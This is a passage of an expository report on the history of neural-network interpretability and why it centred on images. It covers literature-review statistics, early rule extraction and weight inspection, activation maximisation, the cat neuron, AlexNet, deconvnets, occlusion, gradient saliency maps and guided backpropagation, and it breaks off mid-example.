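# Why interpretability research concentrated on computer vision

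## How far interpretability research concentrated on images

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained model computes, or why it gave a particular output. Much of it concerns neural networks, models in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The field exists because nobody chooses the individual weights, and engineers learn very little from reading them. It is also called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Many authors treat the two names as synonyms, while some distinguish them but disagree about how.

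In the 2010s, the best-known products of interpretability research were pictures. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each of a set of labels. Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, it gives its highest score to "dog". A second program then colours the photograph by how much each region contributed to that score, so that the dog appears bright and the lawn dark. Most viewers will feel they have checked that the model got the right answer for the right reason.

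For most of the decade, the classifier in such an example would have been a convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small filters across the whole image, layer after layer. A filter is a grid of weights, often three pixels by three. The network multiplies the weights by the values of the pixels under them, adds up the products, then moves the grid along and repeats. The resulting sheet of numbers becomes the input to the next layer. Since most layers roughly preserve the image's layout, a researcher can often trace a number deep inside the network back to a place in the photograph.

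Each colour represents an attribution, a number that measures how much one part of the input contributed to the output. One crude way to get attributions is to cover a region of the image with a grey square and run the classifier again. If the score for "dog" falls from 0.90 to 0.35 when the square hides the dog's head, the head gets an attribution of 0.55. If the score falls only to 0.88 when the square hides a patch of lawn, the lawn gets 0.02. The attributions, drawn as colours over the image, form a heatmap, which many papers call a saliency map.

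The viewer of the dog picture has judged the heatmap's plausibility, which is how far an explanation agrees with what a person expects or finds convincing. Plausibility is different from faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. If most dogs in the training photographs stood on grass, the network might learn to score "dog" highly whenever an image contained a lot of green. Grass would then be a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the label in the data but is not what the label means. A faithful heatmap would highlight the grass, and the viewer might well think the heatmap was wrong. A method that highlighted the most prominent object in any photograph would highlight the dog and convince the viewer, even though it revealed nothing about the network.

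*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) points out that an odd-looking explanation can come from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and that people cannot tell which just by looking. It cites an experiment that produced heatmaps that looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that only traces outlines.

A heatmap helps explain one score for one photograph of a dog, but it doesn't show what the network does with the next dog. Other researchers explain parts of the model itself. They might want to know what pattern makes a particular unit respond in any image. One way to find out is to adjust an image by optimisation until it excites the unit as strongly as possible, though the resulting picture doesn't show whether that unit mattered to any given output.

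### A count at twelve conferences

Figures on how heavily the research concentrated on images come from the same systematic review by Nauta and colleagues of how researchers evaluate explanations. They chose twelve large conferences: two in computer vision (CVPR and ICCV), one in language processing (ACL), three in machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), two in general artificial intelligence (AAAI and IJCAI), and four in data mining, web research and search (KDD, ICDM, WWW and SIGIR). In May 2021 they searched a computer science bibliography for papers from 2014 to 2020 whose titles contained a word beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret".

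The search returned 606 papers. Excluding workshop papers, tutorials and similar items left 494. Of these, 361 dealt with explaining a machine-learning model, and 312 introduced a new method for doing it. Two reviewers both checked 81 of the papers, many of them because the first reviewer had doubts, and agreed on how to classify 68. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when reviewers always agree, was 0.625. This is respectable for a set weighted towards hard cases.

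Three quarters of the 312 papers (75%) explained neural networks. Images, text and tables were the most common inputs. Images made up the majority of the papers that presented heatmaps, whereas text inputs went mostly with explanations in words. Some 64% of the papers explained a single output, as the dog heatmap does, and 30% inspected some property of the model as a whole. Among the 49 papers that applied or evaluated existing methods without adding a new one, the share concerned with single outputs rose to 82%. (A paper could fall under several headings, so the shares need not add up to 100.)

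These figures are slightly weaker evidence of a concentration on images than they might seem. A paper on neural networks need not be about images, and the link between images and heatmaps comes partly from the review's definition of a heatmap, which requires at least two dimensions. A photograph meets that requirement more readily than a row of a table, which has only one. The most common form of explanation was a list of importance scores, which appeared in 27% of the papers and with every type of input. Images were far from the only type of input studied at these conferences. They were most dominant in papers that used heatmaps, the format most like a photograph and the one outsiders came to associate with the field.

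The review also found that 33% of its 312 papers supported their explanations only with anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look reasonable. About 58% used a quantitative test, and 22% ran a user study. Only 23% of those user studies recruited domain experts, or roughly 16 papers.

The share of papers that relied only on anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. About half of the papers at the more applied conferences relied only on anecdotes, compared with 20% to 30% at the more theoretical ones. A persuasive example was therefore often enough to publish a method. These figures cover all types of input, so they are not evidence that work on images was evaluated less rigorously than other work.

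For the papers with quantitative tests, Nauta and colleagues also recorded which qualities were measured. The two most common were coherence, the review's term for roughly what this report calls plausibility, and output-completeness, meaning that the explanation contains enough to account for the output. A tester might check output-completeness by hiding everything except the highlighted region and seeing whether the label stays the same. Correctness, the review's term for faithfulness, was measured less often than either.

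The review's search terms probably led it to undercount research on images. They exclude papers whose titles use "visualizing" or "saliency" but no form of "explain" or "interpret". The review contains only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, and it suggests that the vocabulary of explainability may not yet have been in use.

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) lists the computer science papers that XAI papers in computer science cite most, which allows a rough check of the search. Judging by their titles, four of the top ten concern image networks. Two of those four titles, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, contain none of the search words. But two of the other six titles also contain none, and ten titles are far too few to estimate how much the search missed.

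The effect of the choice of venues is harder to judge. The twelve conferences exclude both ECCV, a major computer vision conference, and EMNLP, a major language processing conference. The first omission tends to lower the share of vision papers, and the second tends to raise it. *A Systematic Review of Explainable CNNs for Image Classification*, which covers the same twelve conferences plus ECCV and several other venues, includes 130 recent papers on convolutional networks for image classification alone. Without a matching review for text or tables, this count doesn't show how large the vision literature is relative to the others, but few other combinations of one model type and one task could fill a survey like it.

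### Outside the machine-learning conferences

Jacovi searched much more broadly, for papers whose title or abstract contained at least two keywords from a list. The list included "saliency", "feature attribution" and the various forms of "explainable" and "interpretable". The search produced 3,101 papers, and using hand-made reading lists and following citations brought the collection to 5,199 by the end of 2022. This collection is an order of magnitude larger than the set from the twelve conferences, although the two cover different years and have different inclusion criteria.

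Computer science is the largest field in the collection and drives its overall growth. Outside it, papers in medicine grew exponentially, with large jumps in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and there are smaller literatures in psychology, engineering, business, law, philosophy and biology. These counts by field don't directly give the share of papers about images, because a paper on chest X-rays may count as medicine and a computer science paper may concern loan applications in a table. They do show how much research on explanation takes place in fields where readers wouldn't expect images.

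In the citation list, too, image work was prominent but did not account for all of the field's common references. The two most cited papers, with 1.4% and 1.0% of the citations, present methods for explaining the predictions of models in general. The four papers on image networks together have about 2.2%. Jacovi warns that the collection leans towards computer science and influential papers.

For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in May 2024 and narrowed 13,860 records to 82 user studies. Tables were the most common input (35 studies), followed by images (27). Each study had to include a working AI model and computer-generated explanations, which excluded studies in which a person played the part of the machine. Of the 82 studies, 75 involved people with formal medical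 knowledge.

The review also lists the studies by type of model. Matching its two lists against each other gives the right-hand column below.

| Type of input | All 82 studies | The 37 studies with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 35 | 8 |
| Images | 27 | 21 |
| Time series | 12 | 7 |
| Video | 8 | 6 |
| Graphs | 7 | 1 |
| Text | 4 | 0 |
| Audio | 1 | 0 |

Some studies used more than one type of input, so the columns add up to more than the totals in their headings. Tabular data was the most common input overall, but among the 37 studies that used a neural network, 21 used images and 8 used tabular data. Most of the tabular studies used other models, such as decision trees and linear models. The choice of explanation methods is consistent with this. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features and works with any kind of model, appeared in 17 studies, while Grad-CAM,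 a heatmap method for convolutional networks, appeared in 7.

This evidence has limits. Thirty-seven studies is a small number, and hospitals produce many scans, so medicine may favour images more than other fields do. All but two of the 82 studies also date from 2019 or later, after the field's habits had formed. But the overall lead of tables is hard to reconcile with a general preference for images across explainable AI.

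In the 2010s, images dominated interpretability research on deep networks (neural networks with many layers) at machine-learning venues, most clearly in the work on heatmaps. They did not dominate explainable AI as a whole, which includes a large body of work on data in tables and on models that are not neural networks.

Interpretability research on deep networks may have concentrated on images for several reasons. Convolutional networks made their great advance in image recognition, so image classifiers were the first deep networks that many people wanted explained. Images are also mathematically convenient because pixel values, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, which makes it easy to calculate how a score responds to each part of an image. Human sight may have mattered as well, since almost anyone can judge at a glance whether a highlighted region contains a dog, but hardly anyone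 can interpret a row of numbers that way. Finally, the vision community's shared datasets, customary figures and standing within machine learning could have drawn newcomers towards images even without these other advantages.

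## Up to 2012: reading small networks by their weights, by rules and by pictures

Researchers explained trained networks long before image classifiers worked well, and the best-known early examples did not involve photographs. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented the training procedure that modern neural networks still rely on. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error in the output, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Nobody specifies what the hidden units, those between input and output, should represent. To show that these units had learned to represent something useful, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams printed the weights and explained them.

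One of their networks had to detect symmetry in a row of six inputs, each on (1) or off (0). It had two hidden units, and its output was supposed to switch on only when the right half of the row mirrored the left. After training, the weights from the six inputs to one hidden unit were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2, so each weight on the left had a partner of equal size and opposite sign on the right. The symmetrical pattern 1 0 1 1 0 1 gives 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0, which leaves the hidden unit off and the output on. If the fourth input switches off, the total rises to 7.2, and the hidden unit comes on and suppresses the output. The other hidden unit had almost the same weights with the signs reversed, so it came on for patterns whose total was negative. The three sizes are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, like the place values of a binary number, so every possible left half produces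 a different total that only its mirror image can cancel.

Another network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and twelve people each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", it had to name the right relatives. It trained on 100 of the 104 possible facts and got the other four right. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated nationality or age. Yet of the six hidden units that received the names, one mainly separated English from Italian people, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

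Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call the 1986 paper arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover a network's algorithm from its weights and activations. They describe it as inspecting every weight and activation and checking whether the learned algorithm matched human intuition about the task. This description fits the family-tree network well, since most people would organise relatives by generation and branch, although the paper interprets only three of the six units individually. It fits the symmetry network less well. A person would probably compare the inputs in pairs, and few would think of weighting them 1, 2 and 4. The 1986 paper calls that solution "elegant" and explains why it works, but doesn't discuss how a person would do the task.

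Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams also made the weights easier to read. They shrank every weight in the family network by 0.2% after each update, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. They then drew the weights as white and black rectangles, with the English people in one row and the Italians below. Readers needed the list of names to interpret the drawings. The paper called them "receptive fields", in quotation marks, borrowing neuroscience's term for the part of the input to which a cell responds, but it also said that the learning procedure, in its current form, was not a plausible model of learning in brains.

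Early examples also came from language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a 1991 study by Jeffrey Elman in its history of the field. Elman reduced the hidden activity of a small network to a few dimensions and traced how it changed as the network processed a sentence word by word.

### Rules and decision trees

A researcher can explain a dozen units by hand but can hardly explain several hundred, so in the 1990s many groups wrote programs that turned a trained network into if-then rules. A rule for a heart-disease network might be "if the patient is over 60 and has chest pain on exertion, then predict disease." Some methods, such as RULEX, needed a network built for the purpose. In RULEX, each hidden unit responded to a limited region of the data. The tutorial *Understanding the data* describes each rule as a list of the "ridges" that had to be active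 for a given class.

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik avoided such requirements by ignoring the network's interior. Their program, TREPAN, built a decision tree, a sequence of questions whose answers lead to a label. The network first labelled the training examples, and TREPAN then looked for the question that best separated the labels. A question could be "do at least two of these three conditions hold?"

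Few training examples reach the lower branches of a tree, so TREPAN generated random cases consistent with the answers so far and used the network to label them. It generated enough to consider at least 1,000 cases for each question. It always extended the branch with the most room for improvement, calculated as the share of cases that reached the branch multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagreed. It stopped at a preset limit of 15 questions.

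They tested it on votes in the US Congress, heart-disease records and two sets of DNA sequences. An "ordinary tree" in the table is one that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data.

| Data | Input features | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Ordinary tree accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
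| Voting | 15 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| DNA promoters | 57 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |

The last column gives fidelity, Craven and Shavlik's term for the share of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same label. Fidelity is weaker than faithfulness, since a tree can reach the network's answers in a different way. But researchers could calculate it as a number, without having to judge whether the tree looked right.

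Mueller and colleagues explain that rule extraction became less useful as networks grew, because larger networks encoded more rules, until the extracted set was too long for anyone to follow. Craven and Shavlik had already found this with earlier algorithms, whose rule sets were typically "far too complex to be comprehensible". They claimed that TREPAN scaled well, but their largest network had 40 hidden units. Capping the number of questions keeps a tree short however large the network is, but a short tree may no longer agree with the network. Craven and Shavlik conceded that some problems might need very large trees.

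Rules are also harder to understand when the inputs are images, because a rule is only as meaningful as the variables it mentions. A doctor can judge whether a rule about cholesterol makes sense, but nobody can do that for a rule about the brightness of the 5,012th pixel, even if the rule is correct.

This work paid little attention to images. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), shows sample decision trees for seven problems, including exchange rates and elevator control, none of them image tasks. It covers visualization methods in about a page of a late chapter on related work.

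Mueller and colleagues attribute the rise of visualization in the 2000s to the failure of rules on larger networks. That explains why researchers looked for an alternative, but not why they chose pictures. They did so partly because visual neuroscience already had a way of describing a single cell with a picture.

### What visual neuroscience supplied

A neuroscientist can't read off a cell's connections the way a programmer can print a network's weights. In work published in 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals patterns of light. They described each cell by the stimulus that excited it, such as a bar at a certain angle in a certain part of the visual field. This description leaves open how the cell's wiring produces the response.

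Bruno Olshausen and David Field connected such cells to a learning procedure in 1996. They took small patches of natural photographs and looked for a set of elementary pictures from which every patch could be approximated using only a few at a time. In symbols, for a patch x, elementary pictures φᵢ and amounts aᵢ, the procedure minimises

‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ).

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the patch. The second is a penalty that grows as more of the amounts differ from zero, and λ sets how much it counts. This method, called sparse coding, found elementary pictures that looked like short edges at various positions and angles, much like the stimuli that excite the "simple cells" Hubel and Wiesel had described. Olshausen and Field drew this comparison in the title of their paper. Barez and colleagues later traced sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a language model's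 activations as a few active features, back to this work.

Image networks trained by other methods often developed similar edge detectors in their first layer, and anyone could see them by printing the weights as a picture. A first-layer unit that receives a patch of 12 by 12 pixels has 144 weights, one for each pixel, so a researcher can print each weight as a shade of grey in its pixel's position. A light stripe beside a dark one is an edge detector. The unit's response is a weighted sum of the pixels, so among all patches of the same overall strength, the one proportional to the weights excites it most. The printed filter is therefore the unit's preferred stimulus, in Hubel and Wiesel's sense.

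The weights of a heart-disease network are as available as those of an image filter, but they cannot be read as a picture. Printed as a row of grey squares, the weights for age, cholesterol and blood pressure would show no recognizable shape, because the order of the inputs and their units of measurement are arbitrary. Recording age in months instead of years, for example, would divide its weight by twelve without changing anything the network computes.

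### Activation maximisation

Printing works only for the first layer, because the weights of later layers apply to the outputs of other units and have no place in the image. One earlier remedy was to add up the first-layer filters, each multiplied by its connection to the later unit, but this ignored the nonlinear steps between layers. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, instead searched for the preferred stimulus directly:

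x* = arg max hᵢⱼ(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here hᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i in layer j, which they took as the unit's total input before the final nonlinear function. The network's weights and biases, θ, stay fixed, and the search varies only the image x. The constraint fixes the image's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, at ρ. Without it, no image would maximize a first-layer unit's activation, because doubling every pixel value doubles the weighted sum of the pixels, and the search would keep raising the contrast indefinitely.

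The search begins with an image of random pixels. The program calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase that activation. It then rescales the image to the average norm of the training images and repeats these steps until the activation hardly increases. Erhan and colleagues ran this search from nine random images for each unit and kept the result with the highest activation.

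They applied it to networks with three hidden layers, trained either on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits or on 12-by-12 patches from Olshausen and Field's photographs. To their surprise, most starting points led to roughly the same picture. Some third-layer units in the digit networks responded most strongly to shapes like incomplete digits, and some units in the photograph networks responded most strongly to corners. They also fed the image made for each unit to the other units, and it mostly activated the unit it was made for.

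Although that last test was a measurement, they wrote that they had no objective way to compare activation maximisation with two other methods. They preferred it because its pictures looked sharper and more interesting. They also reported that the search no longer settled on a single picture for patches of 20 by 20 pixels, and suspected that the method had worked on smaller patches because those were simple. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) later added further constraints to make the pictures more recognisable.

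Erhan and colleagues compared their approach to neuroscientists' study of individual neurons and said it had the same limitations. They hoped to compare their higher-level units with features that researchers presume the visual cortex encodes. Their techniques assumed inputs that can be displayed and are "meaningful for humans", and they tested the techniques only on image data. In principle, the same search works on a table of medical records, but it would return an imaginary patient who activates the unit, and someone would then have to work out what was distinctive about that patient.

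### The cat neuron

Some neuroscientists had conjectured that the brain contains "grandmother neurons", cells that respond only to one kind of object or even to one person. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues asked whether a network could develop such a unit from unlabelled images. Citing Olshausen and Field as a strong influence, they trained a network with a billion weights to reconstruct its input from sparse features. Training on 10 million frames from YouTube videos took three days on 1,000 machines.

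They then looked for units that could tell faces from other objects. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and recorded the best accuracy. The best unit reached 81.7% on a test set where answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%. When they retrained without the images that had detectable faces, the best unit reached only 72.5%, which is good evidence that the original unit had learned from faces.

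The unit that became famous responded to cat faces. Its accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no" and 66.0% for the best unit in the same network before training. Training had clearly made a difference, but the cat neuron still misclassified about 7,200 of the 28,409 test images. Its score is also somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test images to choose both the unit and its threshold, though the simple filters they used for comparison had the same advantage.

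To show what the units had learned, Le and colleagues printed the test images that activated each one most strongly, along with an optimised image from a search like the one above. For the search they cited Erhan and colleagues and a 2005 paper by Berkes and Wiskott in the *Journal of Vision*. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits Erhan and colleagues with introducing the problem, but vision research may have posed it earlier. Le and colleagues took the pictures as confirmation that the units had learned the concepts of faces, cats and bodies. This claim is too strong, because an optimised image shows the peak of a unit's response, and a unit whose peak looks just like a cat can still respond fairly strongly to many things that are not cats.

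Public accounts of the network focused on the cat and the comparison with the brain. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, a post on Google's blog, Dean and Ng (2012), who had co-written the paper, invited readers to think of the network as a small "newborn brain" and reported its discovery of cats with amusement. Markoff (2012), in *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, wrote in the *New York Times* that the network appeared to mirror biologists' theories of how neurons learn to detect objects. But in the same article, Ng called the comparison of the network's parameters to synapses "a loose and frankly awful analogy". The paper noted that the human visual cortex is about a million times larger than the network.

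Some practitioners valued the work for other reasons. A Google employee's blog post, Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, called the paper really important and stressed how far sheer computing power had improved on the previous best results. Google's post and the newspaper article also reported the network's gains in general object recognition. Both printed the cat neuron's picture of a cat without giving the neuron's accuracy.

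## 2012 to 2015: image classifiers improve and pixels prove easy to work with

AlexNet, the network that won most vision researchers over to deep learning, learned from labelled photographs, whereas the network with the cat neuron had learned from unlabelled video frames. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described AlexNet, later named after Alex Krizhevsky, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it on 1.2 million pictures from ImageNet, a collection that online workers had sorted by what the pictures showed. They entered a version in that year's ImageNet contest, where each program could make five guesses at a photograph's label out of 1,000 possible labels. The top-5 error, the share of photographs for which all five guesses are wrong, was 15.3% for their entry and 26.2% for the runner-up. Their entry averaged the outputs of seven networks,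 but a single network had an error of only 18.2%.

AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters, and took the raw colour values of pixels as input. Krizhevsky and colleagues could say little about how it worked. They printed the 96 filters of the first layer, which showed edges and coloured blobs. They also compared photographs by their activations in the last hidden layer, and found that pictures of elephants in different poses had similar activations. Neither result explained how the layers in between used edges to recognise objects.

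Vision researchers had reason to mind not understanding how their networks worked. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading vision conference had once rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most of the field then believed that people had to design such systems by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. Krizhevsky and colleagues were on the winning side of this dispute, but their account fits what happened next. Within a year or two the field had switched to networks that nobody had designed by hand, and had given up the understanding that came with doing so.

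The first papers on the inner workings of these networks cited AlexNet's success as their motivation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) described understanding convolutional networks as "particularly relevant" now that they were the usual choice for recognising images. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) argued that without such understanding, researchers could improve the networks only by trial and error.

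Researchers also no longer needed to train a network to study one. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics cards. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) promised to release the parameters of a network with the same design so that others could skip this step. The software toolkit that Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) described in *Caffe* came with a trained AlexNet for academic use. *DISA at ImageCLEF 2014 Revised* (2014) describes a program for labelling photographs that used the last hidden layer of Krizhevsky's network without retraining any of it.

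Mueller and colleagues consider this a turning point. Before 2012, they write, each study built its own model, which was usually easier to understand. Afterwards many groups worked with the same few large, opaque models, which favoured quick methods such as visualizations and saliency maps. Shared models explain the growth of this research better than its beginning, though, because Zeiler and Fergus trained their own networks, as did Simonyan and colleagues. In 2013 both groups had access to a published design and a public dataset, which were enough for Zeiler and Fergus to build a copy of AlexNet whose error was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's.

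### Deconvolution

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to find which pattern in a photograph made a particular unit respond. A convolutional layer in AlexNet applies its filters, then replaces every negative result with zero, a step called ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit". Some layers then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Their method, the deconvolutional network or "deconvnet", works back through these steps towards the pixels.

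The deconvnet starts by running a photograph through the network as usual. In the layer of interest, it sets every activation to zero except the one under study. Then it reverses the pooling. If a neighbourhood held the values 1, 5, 2 and 0, pooling kept only the 5 and discarded its position. The deconvnet therefore records where each maximum was, puts the value back there and fills the other three places with zeros. Next it sets any negative values to zero. Finally, it applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value back over the area it came from. It repeats these last three steps for each layer below until it reaches the pixels.

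For a random selection of filters, Zeiler and Fergus printed the reconstructions for the nine strongest responses next to the image patches that caused them. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, and those in the third to textures such as mesh. Some in the fourth layer responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some in the fifth to whole objects, such as keyboards, in varying positions. The nine patches for one fifth-layer filter had little in common. The reconstructions suggested that the filter responded to grass in the background, which someone looking only at the patches would probably have missed.

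The reconstructions are easy to recognise partly because each one uses the record of maxima from a particular image, so it looks like a small piece of that image with some parts stronger than others. It shows what activated the unit in that image, and other images may activate the unit in other ways.

### A change to AlexNet's first layer

Zeiler and Fergus used their pictures to change the network, while most work of this kind ended with the pictures. AlexNet's first-layer filters measured 11 by 11 pixels and moved 4 pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. Printed as images, these filters showed mostly very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. Zeiler and Fergus's reconstructions from the second layer also showed aliasing, the false patterns that sampling fine detail too sparsely produces. They reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2, after which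 the second-layer pictures looked cleaner.

The error fell as well. All the figures below are for single networks.

| Network | Top-5 error on validation images |
|---|---|
| AlexNet as published | 18.2% |
| Zeiler and Fergus's copy of AlexNet | 18.1% |
| Their revised network | 16.5% |
| Revised network with more filters in layers 3 to 5 | 16.0% |

An improvement of 1.6 or 1.7 percentage points is better evidence for a visualization method than a convincing picture, because the revised network could have performed worse. But the new first layer may not account for all of the improvement. Krizhevsky and colleagues had split AlexNet across two graphics cards and left out many of the connections between the halves, and the revised network restored those connections in layers 3 to 5. Zeiler and Fergus did not report the effect of each change separately. Half of the diagnosis came from printing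 the first-layer filters, which researchers had been able to do for years. They needed the deconvnet only to find the aliasing in the second layer. The last half point, from 16.5% to 16.0%, came from trying different layer sizes, which is the sort of trial and error that Zeiler and Fergus had hoped to replace.

### Covering the image with a grey square

Zeiler and Fergus also brought the grey-square test, known as occlusion, to this line of work. They slid the square across the whole photograph to check whether the classifier was recognising the object or relying on its surroundings. The test needs no access to the network's interior.

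One photograph showed a Pomeranian with a ball. Covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian" and, if the ball was still visible, made "tennis ball" the most probable label. This is more informative than a bright patch over the face because it shows which label the classifier would produce without the face.

The other two photographs show that a strongly active filter may matter little to the answer. In a picture of a car, the strongest fifth-layer filter responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the score depended most on the wheel. In a picture of people with an Afghan hound, the strongest filter responded to the faces, but the score for the breed depended on the dog. Someone who explained these outputs by visualizing the most active filter would have picked the wrong part of both photographs.

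Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to test the deconvnet. When the square covered the part of the photograph that a reconstruction had picked out, the filter's activity dropped sharply. They took this as validation of their other reconstructions too. This does test faithfulness, because it compares the reconstruction with the network's behaviour, but the paper shows the test for only three photographs.

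They also covered the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in five pictures of dogs and measured how consistently the activations changed from one dog to the next. A lower score meant a more consistent change. In the fifth layer, the scores were 0.069 for left eyes, 0.067 for right eyes and 0.079 for noses, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen areas. The network seemed to treat one dog's eye somewhat like another's, although nobody had labelled any eyes. By the seventh layer, the difference had almost disappeared, with scores of 0.068 to 0.069 for eyes and noses and 0.073 for random areas.

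Occlusion is slow because every position of the square needs another run of the network. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, says that one image takes hundreds of runs, and that the choice of mask is arbitrary, since a blur or a circle would do as well as a grey square. The size of the mask also affects the result. In The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* (2021), Ali Abdalla divided a photograph of a Dobermann into nine squares and blacked them out one at a time. Hiding the most important square lowered the classifier's confidence from 95% to 67%. Smaller squares would give a finer map, but he notes that hiding any one of them might barely change the output, because the network can still use the rest of the dog.

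### Gradient maps

Simonyan and colleagues avoided the repeated runs by calculating derivatives, which measure how fast a network's score for "dog" changes as each pixel value changes. The score is a complicated function of the pixels, but very close to a given photograph it behaves almost like a weighted sum of them, with the derivatives as the weights. Backpropagation, the training procedure from 1986, can calculate all of these derivatives in a single backward pass if it continues back to the pixels.

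Each pixel has three derivatives, one for each of its colour channels (red, green and blue). Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and kept the largest. If S is the score for the chosen class and Iᵢⱼₖ is the value of colour k in row i and column j, the map is

Mᵢⱼ = maxₖ |∂S/∂Iᵢⱼₖ|.

A pixel with derivatives of 0.3 for red, −0.8 for green and 0.1 for blue would get the value 0.8. The negative sign means that more green would lower the score, but the map omits the sign. A pixel is bright if the score is sensitive to it, whether changing it would raise or lower the score.

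The pixels with the largest values are the ones that need to change least to affect the score most. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one could expect such pixels to lie on the object. They tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, in which programs had to name the object and draw a box around it. They took the 5% of pixels with the largest values as a sample of the object's colours, and the 30% with the smallest values as a sample of the background's. A standard program then used these samples to separate the object from the background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object.

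Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. But they had trained their network only on labels, without boxes, and it still did better than their fully supervised entry from the year before, which had an error of 50.0%. The map clearly contained some information about where objects were. It is hard to tell how much, because the colour program also helped locate the objects, and the earlier entry differed in other ways besides how it found them.

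The contest also measured how closely the box matched the object's position, not whether the map showed what the network relied on. If a network recognized dogs by the grass around them, an accurate map would have highlighted the grass and produced a bad box.

Simonyan and colleagues also used derivatives for activation maximisation, making images that scored highly for a chosen class. This was simpler than finding the cat neuron because every output of an ImageNet classifier already had a name.

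### Guided backpropagation

Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet and the gradient map are nearly the same calculation. Both treat filters and max pooling the same way on the way back through the network, and they differ only at the ReLU steps. The gradient calculation lets a signal through a ReLU if the unit's input was positive when the network processed the photograph, while the deconvnet lets the signal through if the signal itself is positive, regardless of the forward input.

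Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules. They had built a network without max pooling, so the deconvnet had no record of maxima to use, and its pictures of the higher layers came out without sharp, recognisable structure. Their method, guided backpropagation, lets a signal through only if both the forward input and the returning signal are positive. Here are the three rules applied to four made-up units:

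| Forward input | Signal from the layer above | Gradient passes back | Deconvnet passes back | Guided backpropagation passes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most important row is the third, where the unit was active and its activity lowered the score. Guided backpropagation removes that information, which the true gradient keeps. Springenberg and colleagues did this to keep units that reduced the score from affecting the picture, and they acknowledged that the result was no longer a true gradient.

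They recommended guided backpropagation because it produced sharper pictures. In side-by-side reconstructions, including some from the trained network supplied with Caffe, its pictures did look cleaner than the alternatives. They did not measure whether the sharper pictures were closer to what the network had computed. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, calls this a major limitation of visualization in general, since the interpretation is subjective and usually relies on visual inspection by the people who invented the method. Later tests found that some of these maps barely depend on what the network has learned.

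### Two methods and three pixels

Gradient maps and occlusion can disagree even when both work exactly as intended. Suppose an image has only three pixels, a, b and c, and the classifier's score is

S = 2a + bc.

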